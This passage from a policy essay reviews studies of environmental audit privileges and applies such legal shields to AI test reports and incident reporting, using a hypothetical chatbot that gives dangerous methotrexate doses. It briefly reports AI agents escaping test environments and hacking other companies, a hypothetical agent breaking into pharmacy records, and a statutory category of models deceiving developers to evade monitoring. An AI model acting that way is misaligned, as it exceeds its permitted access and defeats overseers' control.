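Stafford's measure also left out violations that companies disclosed under the audit policy. A company that reports a mislabelled drum before an inspector finds it therefore has a better compliance record, even though it broke the same rule. Disclosure may still help the environment, since the company has to correct the violation, but it doesn't mean the company breaks the law less often. The measure also counted a missing form the same as a leaking landfill.

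To separate the effects of inspections and violations on each other, Stafford needed a factor that affects where inspectors go but not whether facilities comply. She used the number of violations found across the state in the previous year, reasoning that facilities would not know it. This is partly reasonable, but whatever caused many facilities to break the rules one year, such as a confusing new requirement, may still be causing violations the next.

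### Toxic emissions

Guerrero and Innes avoided the problem of undetected violations by measuring pollution, using the Toxics Release Inventory, a public EPA database in which companies report their own releases. The fullest account, Guerrero (2011), in *Essays in Regulatory Economics*, covers 172 hazardous air pollutants released by 92 manufacturing industries in the 50 states from 1989 to 2003. The analysis compares each industry in each state with itself over time. It controls for national changes from year to year and for factors such as state income, population, spending and voting.

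A privilege that covered civil and administrative cases but not criminal ones was associated with a fall in toxic emissions of about 35% of the average. Adding immunity for the same kinds of case was associated with a rise of about 27%. Both estimates are very uncertain. Guerrero's margins of error imply that the privilege could plausibly have reduced emissions by anywhere from 4% to 66%, and that immunity could have had no effect.

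Nearly every state that granted immunity also had a privilege, so the immunity estimate measures the effect of adding immunity to a privilege, as Guerrero explains. In a state with both, the two effects nearly cancel out, leaving emissions about 7% lower than with neither law, a difference too uncertain to distinguish from no change. The study suggests that states with both laws gave up most of the benefit of having a privilege, but it does not show that their emissions rose.

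Inspections under the Clean Air Act followed the same pattern as emissions. Privilege reduced inspections by 13% to 23%, depending on the model, while immunity raised them by 17% to 23% in the industry data and by more in data on individual plants. Guerrero and Innes had predicted this result, expecting immunity to weaken companies' incentive to prevent pollution, so that regulators would have to watch them more closely.

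Some of the increase in inspections may come from follow-up visits. A company that claims immunity has to correct the violation, and a regulator may visit the plant to check. If the EPA's database records these visits as inspections, immunity would raise the count even if companies were as careful as before.

The emissions figures could also be misleading. Many of the violations that companies disclose are failures to report chemicals, and a company that corrects one may report more emissions than before while releasing the same amount. If immunity encouraged more of these corrections, some of the apparent increase could be pollution that had previously gone unreported. The same bias would make the benefit of a privilege look too small.

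### How firm are the estimates?

The results depend partly on how researchers measure pollution. Measuring emissions in pounds counts all chemicals equally, although some are far more dangerous. When Guerrero and Innes weighted each chemical by its toxicity, emissions were about 22% higher in states with a privilege, though this estimate was only weakly significant.

They had good reasons to distrust the weighted figures. Scientists measure the toxicity of different chemicals in units that are not comparable, and asbestos is weighted so heavily that it can dominate the total. Their main result is supported by a simpler check that counted only pounds of the most toxic chemicals. Those emissions were about 10% lower with a privilege and 23% higher with added immunity. Still, the weighted measure comes closest to what people living near a factory care about, and by that measure emissions were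 higher with a privilege.

The estimates also changed as the study developed. The 2008 draft by Guerrero and Innes covered all the toxic releases in the database, not just regulated air pollutants. In comparable models, the estimated reduction in pollution from a privilege was 16% in the draft and 22% in the later version, while the estimated increase from immunity rose from 12% to 17%. The draft also concluded that state policies modelled on the EPA's reduced pollution, but that effect was absent from the later version. The findings on privilege and immunity were more consistent between versions, and Guerrero and Innes (2013) still concluded in *Self-Policing Statutes* that privilege tends to reduce pollution.

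The effects also depended on whether the laws covered criminal cases. In the 2011 version, a privilege that also covered criminal cases had about a third of the benefit of a narrower one, while extending immunity to criminal cases cancelled more than half of the increase in emissions. Guerrero suggests that fear of prosecution discourages managers from auditing more than anything else does, and that criminal immunity removes this fear more effectively than a criminal privilege. This explanation is possible, but it came after the results. Only 14 states offered any protection in criminal cases during the period, and six of them later removed it.

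Even fewer states help separate the effects of privilege from those of immunity. Of the 26 states with either kind of law in Guerrero's data, 20 had both, so the comparison depends mainly on the other six. Arkansas, Illinois, Indiana and Oregon had only a privilege, and New Jersey and Rhode Island had only immunity. If something else reduced pollution in Illinois and Indiana in the late 1990s, the reduction could look like an effect of granting a privilege without immunity.

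Researchers disagree on which states belong in this group. Stafford lists Mississippi as having only a privilege, but Guerrero lists it as having both protections. Stafford names Rhode Island as the only state with immunity alone, and Hester lists New Jersey's statute among the privilege laws. Hester dates Kentucky's law to 1994, and Guerrero dates it to 1996. These differences could change the result here, though they would hardly matter in a study of thousands of independent decisions.

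Stafford and Guerrero found the same pattern for hazardous waste and air pollution, but their agreement is less reassuring than it seems. They used different measures of harm but largely the same states and years, so an unrelated event in a few states could have distorted both results.

Guerrero and Innes argue that states did not pass the laws in response to conditions in any one industry, because the average industry produced only 3.5% of its state's emissions. They also cite later work by Stafford, which found that states' environmental budgets did not predict which states adopted audit laws. These points make it less likely that pollution caused the laws, but they do not rule out a third factor, such as a new governor who changed several environmental policies at once.

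### Do audits improve compliance?

A law that prompts more companies to audit benefits the environment only if the audits lead to repairs or better prevention. Earnhart and Harrington (2014) point out in *Effect of audits on the extent of compliance with wastewater discharge limits* that audits could make compliance worse by distracting staff with administrative work.

Khanna and Widyawati found that facilities that audited were more likely to comply with the Clean Air Act at the time. They modelled the decision to audit together with compliance because well-run companies may be more likely to audit, in which case a simple comparison would overstate the effect of audits.

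Evans, Liu and Stafford (2011), in *Do Environmental Audits Improve Long-term Compliance*, also allowed for this problem. They used records from Michigan, where a company that wants immunity must tell the state before it starts an audit. Among manufacturers that produced hazardous waste, they found that auditing had no significant long-run effect on compliance or on the chance of an inspection. Facilities with poor compliance records were less likely to audit, so the law was not reaching the companies that most needed audits.

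The Michigan notices are better evidence of auditing than a company's answer to a survey, but a facility could audit without sending a notice, especially if it did not expect to need immunity. Michigan also had both a privilege and immunity throughout the period, so the study can show the effects of audits but not of the laws.

The two studies differ in several ways that could explain their results. One examined immediate compliance with air pollution rules, and the other examined long-run compliance with hazardous waste rules. Khanna and Widyawati knew only whether a facility's parent company reported having an audit programme, whereas the Michigan notices named the facility itself.

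In *Firm Decision-making Structure and Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (2012), Evans, Liu and Stafford tested whether this last difference mattered. They identified 171 companies that each owned more than one Michigan facility regulated under the Clean Air Act. At 155 of them, either every facility had filed a notice or none had. The other 16 companies owned 140 facilities and audited only some of them. A study that relied on the parent company's answer would misclassify some of those facilities.

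The estimated effect of auditing on compliance changed when the analysis accounted for how companies make these decisions. Evans, Liu and Stafford (2015), in *Standardization and the Impacts of Voluntary Program Participation*, reached the same conclusion and urged caution about studies that assume a company treats all its facilities alike. These findings undermine the most favourable evidence on audits but do not show that audits are useless.

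### What happens after a company discloses

Stafford's *Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing* (2007) found that regulators were less likely to inspect facilities after they reported their own violations to the EPA. Facilities that faced frequent inspections were also more likely to report violations. A company might therefore report a minor violation partly to reduce future inspections.

This makes a discloser's later record hard to interpret, because inspectors who visit less often will find fewer violations whether or not the company has improved. Pollution is a better test of improvement. Researchers followed facilities that had committed to police themselves and found that, on average, accidents and other abnormal events there released toxic pollution less often, and that regulators reduced their scrutiny. The evidence was strongest for facilities with good compliance records.

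A promise to self-police thus seems to be a useful signal from a company that was already reliable, but a weak one from a company with a history of violations. Regulators would do better to consider a company's record along with its disclosures than to inspect every discloser less often. The safest approach would be to keep inspecting some disclosers at random, which would also show whether they deserved fewer inspections.

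### Does a shield need inspectors behind it?

In the models of self-reporting, even a large discount on the fine is worth little to a company if nobody inspects it. An audit privilege could still be valuable without inspections, because it also protects the company in lawsuits brought by neighbours.

Stafford's finding that frequently inspected facilities disclose more supports the models. The earlier hazardous waste study also supports them, because it found that facilities inspected the year before were less likely to commit violations and that this difference grew after the EPA's audit policy took effect. But criminologists tested whether inspections and enforcement actions made companies more likely to use the policy, and found no evidence that they did.

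The evidence for conventional enforcement is stronger. The economist Wesley Blundell compared manufacturers affected by a change in Clean Air Act enforcement with similar plants in nearby southern states. Enforcement improved compliance, with the largest gains at plants where complying was likely to cost the most. A penalty discount for disclosing violations is least likely to attract these plants, because the EPA still makes companies pay back what they saved by breaking the law.

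No state has tried an audit law without inspections, so the studies cannot show whether one would work on its own. Neither Stafford nor Guerrero tested whether state privileges worked better where inspectors visited more often. The fall in inspections in privilege states is sometimes presented as a saving for the government. It may be one if companies are policing themselves, but it would be a loss if regulators gave up on inspections because the privilege made them less productive.

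### Why the studies disagree about privilege

Khanna and Widyawati found that facilities complied with the Clean Air Act less often in states with a privilege, and that immunity made no significant difference. This is nearly the opposite of what Stafford and Guerrero found.

Company size may explain the conflict. If large companies would audit even without a privilege, having one does not lead them to look for more problems. It still protects them if they are slow to fix what they find, although most statutes withdraw the protection from a company that does not correct violations promptly. Smaller companies, which account for much of the data Stafford and Guerrero used, might start auditing because of the privilege. The heater example predicts this combination of effects, but nobody has tested the prediction by comparing large and small companies in the same states.

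Guerrero and Innes attribute lower emissions to increased auditing, but they had no data on audits. The two studies that did measure auditing found that the laws did not increase it. A privilege might have made existing audits more thorough, or affected only companies outside the S&P 500. If neither happened, something else probably caused much of the fall in emissions.

The evidence for immunity is weaker than the evidence for privilege. Neither Stafford nor Guerrero found that adding immunity to a privilege reduced violations or pollution, and both found that it was associated with more inspections. Khanna and Widyawati found no benefit from immunity either. A state that already has a privilege therefore has little reason to expect that adding immunity will make factories cleaner, though the evidence does not prove that immunity does harm.

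When Gray and colleagues reviewed the research on self-auditing and compliance in July 2026, the newest studies they discussed were the two from 2011.

### The experiment that would settle it

Hester argues that both supporters and opponents of audit privileges rely on assumptions with little evidence behind them. He writes that "we lack comprehensive data" on whether privileges promote good behaviour or stop regulators from enforcing the law. He proposes a field experiment that courts or federal agencies could use to design a federal audit privilege without waiting for a new statute.

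A good experiment would randomly assign companies to receive a privilege, penalty immunity, both or neither. This would separate the effects of the two protections, which state laws usually combine. The experiment should assign whole companies rather than individual plants, because a head office that designs one audit programme for all its plants would blur the difference between protected and unprotected ones.

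The experimenters would also need to vary how often inspectors visited within each group, to see whether the effect of the legal protections depends on the threat of detection. To measure compliance fairly, they would send a separate team of inspectors to a random sample of plants in every group, without telling the team which plants were protected. Researchers bound to secrecy would record how many audits each company did, what the audits found and how long repairs took. Air and water monitors would measure pollution directly.

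The trial would have to be large. Suppose a privilege reduces the share of facilities with a violation from 18% to 15%, as Stafford estimated. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the team would need to inspect about 2,400 facilities with a privilege and as many without one. That is half the number in Stafford's national sample, and assigning whole companies would raise the number needed. No single state is likely to have enough large hazardous waste facilities, so the trial would need many states or the federal government.

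Regulators can run randomised trials on a smaller scale. Gray and colleagues describe one in which customised email reminders made holders of federal water permits more likely to report on time. An agency can send emails on its own authority, but a privilege has to bind the courts. An experiment testing a privilege would work only if companies could count on protection before they began their audits. Judges usually rule on a privilege after the audit is over, so Congress is better placed than the courts to authorise the experiment.

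The main objection is that the lottery would affect people who had not agreed to take part. If a protected plant contaminated a family's well, the family could lose access to the audit report because of a random draw. Congress could let injured people obtain the reports anyway, but then the trial would not test the privilege's protection against private lawsuits.

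## Applying these shields to AI safety testing and incidents

Nobody appears to have run the experiment that Hester proposed, so anyone drafting a shield for AI developers has to reason from existing shields. Those shields would treat the same AI test report very differently.

### One test report under five shields

Suppose a company plans to release a general-purpose chatbot. In March its testers ask 2,000 questions about medicines, and 14 of the answers contain a dangerous dose. The testers work out that the model often gives a daily schedule for methotrexate, which arthritis patients take once a week. They write a report that describes the errors, explains the likely cause and recommends postponing the release. Managers add a filter instead. In a second test, three of 2,000 answers are still dangerous, and the company releases the model in June. In August a user follows one of those answers,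 takes methotrexate every day and ends up in hospital.

The user already has the chat log. If the user sued and no shield applied, the user's lawyers could also get the raw test results, the testers' report and the managers' messages about the release. A state attorney general who opened an investigation could demand the same documents. Rival developers, whose models may make the same mistake, would see the documents only if they came out in court.

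With a bar like the NTSB's, a public board would investigate the overdose and publish its conclusions, but neither side could use the board's report in the damages suit. The user could still get the testers' report from the company, because the bar covers only what the board writes. Rivals would learn the most under this arrangement, and the company would get the least protection. But if courts followed the Tesla ruling, the user could not cite a board report on an earlier overdose to prove that the company knew of the danger.

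A waiver like the one for pilots would let the company, or one of its testers, describe the problem to a neutral custodian, which would remove the names and publish the rest. A regulator could not use a report filed in March to punish the company. A report filed in August would describe an injury, and NASA passes accident reports on with the name attached. The company probably could not avoid a fine either, because the pilots' waiver covers only inadvertent violations and the managers knew about the errors when they released the model. The user could demand the company's own records whether it reported in March or August.

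A privilege like the Patient Safety Act's would be the worst of the five for the user. The company would run its tests through a protected evaluation system and send the report to a listed safety organisation. Neither the user nor the regulator could obtain the report, even though the managers had rejected its advice. The Act does not protect patients' charts, but the March tests have no equivalent record. The dangerous answers exist only because the company asked the questions, so a court might treat the raw results as privileged too. But if a regulation required dosing tests, the results would probably fall outside the privilege, like the hospital incident reports in Kentucky and Florida.

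The Texas environmental audit privilege might not apply, because it protects reviews of compliance with the law, and no American law appears to set a maximum rate of dosing errors for chatbots. If one did, the privilege would depend on whether a judge found that the managers had kept working on the problem. They added a filter promptly but stopped while the chatbot still gave three dangerous answers in 2,000. If the privilege applied, the user and the regulator could not get the report, though the regulator could put its own questions to the chatbot.

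A penalty reduction like the EPA's doesn't restrict the use of evidence, but it applies only if the company has broken a rule. For the full reduction, the company would have to disclose the violation within 21 days and correct it within 60. A company that met those deadlines after the June release might have fixed the error before the user asked about methotrexate. After the overdose, the exclusion for serious harm would probably rule out the reduction.

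| Model for the shield | What the injured user could get | What the regulator could get | What rivals could get |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB bar | The company's test report and raw results; the board's report, but not for use at trial | All of these | The board's report |
| Pilots' waiver | The company's test report and raw results | The same records, plus a nameless report it cannot use for enforcement | The nameless report |
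| Patient Safety Act | The chat log, and any records that another law requires | Records that another law requires | General advice from the safety organisation |
| Texas audit privilege | The test report only if the privilege does not apply or the company stopped working on the repair | The same, plus its own tests of the chatbot | Nothing |
| EPA penalty cut | The test report, the raw results and the published settlement | The company's disclosure, and the test report if it needs it | The published settlement |

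### What California, New York and the EU have adopted

California and New York have passed laws that make companies report serious incidents if they train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The overdose would probably not trigger either law. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the enacted text, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone steals, changes or gets unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and a person dies or gets hurt.
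2. A catastrophic risk results in harm. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or gets hurt.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

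A chatbot that gives a wrong answer is not out of its developer's control in any ordinary sense, and one overdose is far short of 50.

Suppose instead that the company lost control of the model and someone got hurt. It would have 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if people were in imminent danger. Journalists could not get the report under the state's public records law, though the state could pass it to legislators, the governor and other agencies. Rivals would have to wait for the anonymized summary that the state must produce each year from 2027. The injured person could demand the company's copy in discovery, because the Act does not limit the use of reports in court and preserves "rights or remedies under existing law".

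California therefore offers only confidentiality protection. A large developer that fails to report can owe up to $1 million, but reporting promptly does not reduce any other penalty.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same four categories and also preserves existing remedies. It does not give private parties a right to sue over violations of the Act itself. Fines for large developers rise to as much as $3 million for repeat violations. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), which takes effect on January 1, 2027, a company has 72 hours to report to a new office in the state's financial regulator. The public cannot get the report through a freedom-of-information request, but the office must consider sending it to the attorney general, who can seek those fines.

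Both laws also make some test results public by requiring large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must keep the unredacted version for five years, which preserves it for plaintiffs as well as regulators.

The EU AI Act has a lower threshold. Its definition of a "serious incident" includes serious harm to one person's health, so the overdose could qualify in Europe, although it would not in California. Article 73 will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report such incidents to national regulators, but it offers them no immunity in exchange. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report to the EU's AI Office. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, find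 the Act's definition somewhat ambiguous but favour its phased approach, which lets a company send a short first report and complete it later.

### The Texas defence for companies that test

The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), in force since January 2026, forbids developing or deploying AI for certain purposes, such as inciting self-harm or discriminating unlawfully. A company is not liable under this law if it discovers its own violation through "testing, including adversarial testing or red-team testing". It is also not liable if it discovers the violation through an internal review and substantially complies with a recognised framework for managing AI risks, such as the federal government's profile for generative AI.

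The defence does not explicitly require a company to report or repair a violation. Read literally, it would protect a company that found a violation and ignored it, whereas the state's environmental audit law would not. A judge might resist that reading, and another part of the statute that contains the defence encourages repair. The attorney general must give a company 60 days' notice before suing, and cannot sue if the company uses that time to cure the violation, document the cure and change its policies to prevent another.

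The defence may seldom matter, because most of the bans require intent, and a company usually knows what it intended without running a test. The intent requirement also puts the overdose outside those bans. The law contains no privilege, and the attorney general can respond to a consumer's complaint by demanding that a company disclose its system's known limitations and the measures it uses to evaluate the system. The law gives the injured user no new right to sue, but it does not appear to stop an ordinary injury suit, in which the March report would be evidence.

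Under one provision, however, the attorney general cannot collect a penalty over a system that nobody has deployed, so the company could not owe one for anything its testers found in March unless it later released the model.

### The federal bills and the cyber-incident model

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals before Congress in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that would evaluate advanced models and could block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Its July version would have required incident reports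 and independent audits, with duties that varied by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

None of the three would clearly limit the use of these reports in court. A bill with no clause on the subject would leave the reports open to discovery, as the California and New York laws do. The omission would matter most in the SAFE AI Act, because the draft would add liability. That would give developers more reason to test for hazards, but it would also increase the legal risk of having a written record of a known hazard.

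Congress has written such a clause before, in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. The act requires companies in sectors such as energy and health care to report major cyber incidents to a federal agency within 72 hours, under rules the agency writes. Nobody can obtain the report through discovery or use it as evidence in a federal or state proceeding. The same protection covers drafts and other records the company created for the "sole purpose" of preparing the report. The public cannot get the report under FOIA, and regulators generally cannot base an enforcement action on information they have only because the company reported it.

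The words "sole purpose" leave a company's ordinary records unprotected. Under the same terms, the chatbot company could withhold the account of the overdose it sent to the government in August, but it would have to give the user the March report, which the testers wrote to help managers decide about the release. The Eleventh Circuit refused to read a "sole purpose" test into the Patient Safety Act, but Congress wrote one into this statute.

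A shield of this kind is easier to justify than a broad privilege because it removes no evidence that existed before the company had to report. It also addresses the Ninth Circuit's concern in *Dowling* about using a document against a firm that the government had forced to write it. But it would do little to encourage testing, because the company would face the same risk as before when its testers wrote down what they found in March.

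### Proposals for a national hub

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care. Eight of the nine have reporting systems beyond independent databases. AI has mainly had volunteer databases of alleged incidents, which lack developers' support and often the details needed to learn from a failure.

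Several proposals would give the government a central role. The longer version of the study, by Wei and Heim (2025), mentions a federal advisory committee's 2023 recommendation for "adverse event reporting" and bills to create or explore a voluntary system at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The institute sets technical standards but does not regulate AI companies, so it could take the role NASA has in aviation, collecting safety reports without being the regulator.

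A hub would have to choose between learning from incidents and punishing companies for them, or run a separate system for each. Wei and Heim found few systems that do both, because companies will not volunteer reports to an agency that may fine them. They also cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected the reports from discovery. The survey shows only what doctors say they would do, and doctors would benefit from that protection. The environmental studies that measured what companies did found no increase in auditing.

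The Federal Railroad Administration copied the aviation system by setting up a confidential reporting system for close calls, also run by NASA. Only 23 of about 800 railroads joined, and some of those later left because they thought it ineffective. Having a neutral custodian was evidently not enough to persuade most railroads to take part.

### The SAFE exchange for AI agents

An industry group published a more detailed plan in August 2026. The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which is separate from the SAFE AI Act, would collect reports of security incidents involving AI agents, systems that can act on other computers. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) asks for comments on a draft by staff at Nvidia, Hugging Face, Cisco and other companies in the Open Secure AI Alliance, and names NASA's reporting system as an example to follow.

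The methotrexate error would not count as a security incident, but it would be one if the same chatbot, working as an agent, broke into a pharmacy's records to check a prescription. Under the proposal described in Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), the company would have to tell the pharmacy as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. It would also publish a preliminary account within 30 days, when appropriate, and report on repairs within 90. Cybersecurity Dive also reports a 72-hour deadline for warning customers of a credible data exposure. The company would have to disclose the break-in even if it had thought the pharmacy was part of a simulation.

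It would also have to preserve the prompts, the agent's actions and the credentials it used. The pharmacy's lawyers would want the same records, and nothing in SAFE would stop them. A TinyFish newsletter item quotes the draft's statement that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights" and expects companies to report less as a result. A private alliance could not change those rights, since only a legislature or a court can create a privilege. TinyFish overstates the contrast with aviation by calling the pilots' penalty waiver statutory. The waiver is an FAA policy, and it does not bind private plaintiffs either.

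The comparison with aviation also mixes two systems, NASA's and the NTSB's. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia executive, told Axios that the software surrounding an agent is like a flight recorder, and that SAFE follows NASA's system in using such data to investigate incidents. But the NTSB uses flight recorders, while NASA relies on accounts from the people who file reports. SAFE would collect evidence as detailed as the NTSB's, without the anonymity NASA gives those people or the legal limits on cockpit recordings.

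Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, once filed a report with NASA after clipping controlled airspace. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, he argues that pilots trust NASA's reporting system because the agency is public, does not regulate them and has no commercial interest in the outcome. SAFE, by contrast, would be run by its participants, with governments as "non-controlling observers". The organisers say that no single vendor or part of the industry would control the findings. That would stop Nvidia, for example, from suppressing a report about itself, but it would not make SAFE independent of the companies as a group. Accascina proposes keeping reports confidential and publishing the lessons by default, with narrow exceptions that someone other than the company can review.

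In response to the worry about missing protections, Nvidia's Julien Soriano told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies want to share. Security teams do regularly exchange information about threats, but usually about attacks by outsiders, while a SAFE report would often describe harm that the company's own product had done to somebody else. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had recently escaped their test environments and hacked other companies, were not members of the alliance when the draft came out.

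### Removing names from a handful of companies

NASA can conceal which pilot filed a report because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counts roughly five frontier AI labs, so a random guess at the source of a report would be right about one time in five. If a custodian published a notice that a leading chatbot gives a daily schedule for methotrexate, anyone could probably identify the chatbot by asking all five companies' chatbots the same question a few thousand times.

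Hospitals and app makers that build on these models could also report incidents. Their names would be easier to hide because there are far more of them than developers, but the model's name would be no easier to hide. The custodian could delay the notice until the developer had fixed the error, or combine several incidents into one notice, though rival developers would then learn about the error later or in less detail.

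Anonymity is only one way to protect a reporter. The ASAP programmes, for example, rely on an agreement with the FAA instead. Wei and Heim found that most compulsory systems for companies do not hide the reporter's identity from the agency. A small industry can therefore have a reporting system, but because removing names would not protect its members, they would need legally binding limits on how reports are used.

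### Companies report for different reasons than pilots

A pilot can protect their own licence by filing a report, but AI testers have no licence to lose, and a company usually decides whether to report. Its lawyers will weigh a regulator's fine against private lawsuits, bad publicity and the value of the information to competitors. Environmental audit laws and the Patient Safety Act are therefore closer precedents than the pilots' waiver, but the evidence that these laws increase reporting or reduce harm is weaker than their supporters suggest.

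Wei and Heim also doubt that the aviation model fits AI. Unions negotiate reporting agreements for airline employees but barely exist in the AI industry. AI developers compete intensely and have been reluctant to share technical details about their models. Harm from one chatbot can turn up in medicine, finance or education, so no single set of specialists would understand every report. Cooperation as close as the FAA's with airlines could also let AI companies capture their regulator.

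Airlines compete and still pool their safety data, so competition alone doesn't prevent sharing. But the chatbot company's rivals would gain directly from reading its report, because they could fix the methotrexate error without paying for the 2,000 questions.

A custodian could instead take reports from individual employees, some of whom California's SB 53 already protects. The law forbids developers to retaliate against staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they warn the attorney general or a federal authority about certain dangers. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. However, the danger must result from a catastrophic risk, so a tester worried about drug doses would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. A reporting system meant to cover ordinary injuries would need broader terms.

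### Few penalties to waive

The value of a penalty waiver depends on the penalty it waives. The FAA can suspend a pilot's licence for breaking any of many detailed rules, but few rules set standards for a chatbot's accuracy or safety. Fines under the new state laws are mostly for failing to publish or report, or for a large developer's failure to follow its own safety framework.

Even where a fine applies, private liability may be much larger. The largest Texas fine for a single violation that a company cannot cure is $200,000, excluding daily fines for continuing violations. If the injured user had a claim worth $5 million, waiving that fine would reduce the company's total potential loss by less than 4%.

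Detection is a further problem. In a comment on Accascina's article, a reader, Justin Philip Flores, points out that air traffic controllers can see a plane stray whether or not the pilot reports it. An AI regulator has no comparable way to observe incidents. Flores adds that the public learned of the recent cases of AI agents escaping from tests only when the companies chose to disclose them. Even a large fine would therefore give a company little reason to seek a waiver for an incident that no outsider could detect.

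This objection is weaker for chatbots sold to the public, because users keep their chats and researchers can test the product. In one of Flores's examples, Hugging Face detected an intrusion by OpenAI's models five days before OpenAI disclosed it. Legislatures could also write more rules or require companies to admit inspectors. Until they do, a shield against private suits would affect companies' decisions more than a waiver of fines would. It would also do more harm to injured people. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that liability for severe harm, with "no blanket safe harbor", would give force to a developer's other duties.

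### What the user could prove without the report

After a plane crash, experts can examine the wreckage, and an injured patient's lawyers can start from the medical chart. A user harmed by a chatbot has only a log of one bad answer. The company may argue that the answer was a rare failure, and if a privilege covers its tests, the user cannot cite the results to show how often such failures occur.

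The user could hire an expert to repeat the test. If the model gives three dangerous answers per 2,000 questions, the expert would need to ask about 2,000 similar questions to have a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. This would cost much less than reconstructing a crash. But the test can be repeated only if the company still has the version that the user relied on, along with the same filter and settings. Companies often replace their models, so any privilege for test reports should require the company to preserve the released version and let an injured person's expert test it.

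Repeating the test would show that the product was dangerous but not that the managers knew it. A user seeking punitive damages would need the March report and the messages about it to prove that knowledge. Lawmakers could protect the testers' opinions and still require the company to disclose the error rates and the date when managers learned of them. This would apply the underlying facts rule to data that a broad privilege might otherwise cover. Testers would still have some reason to write cautiously, since 14 dangerous answers in 2,000 is damaging even without commentary.

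The opposite risk is that nobody writes the report. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that firms that fear litigation deliberately keep fewer records of cyber incidents. If the chatbot company did the same, the user would have no March report to ask for, and the engineers would have no written diagnosis to work from.

### Requiring reports instead of rewarding them

Lawmakers could require companies to report while offering them little in return. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 90% of the reports in the main federal database of drug and device problems come from manufacturers that are legally required to file them. They also describe a 2023 study of state laws that require companies to report data breaches to the attorney general. Complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies took more care. Few studies of privileges measure harm as this one does,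 though victims' complaints are an imperfect count of thefts.

Companies have used gaps in such laws to avoid reporting problems. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report thefts in which the thief had also taken the key. In states that closed the gap, consumers' complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. Carmakers exploited vague federal requirements by denying that the problems they knew about were safety defects. If an AI law required reports of "serious" errors, companies could likewise deny that the three dangerous answers were serious.

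A duty to report also does nothing about hazards that a company has not looked for. If the chatbot company had never asked its 2,000 questions, it would have had nothing to report until August. A legislature could require dosing tests before release, but it would have to specify which drugs, how many questions and what error rate. Developers could then treat those requirements as the limit of what they needed to test. The law would still depend on testers being willing to look for hazards that no regulator had listed and to write down what they found.
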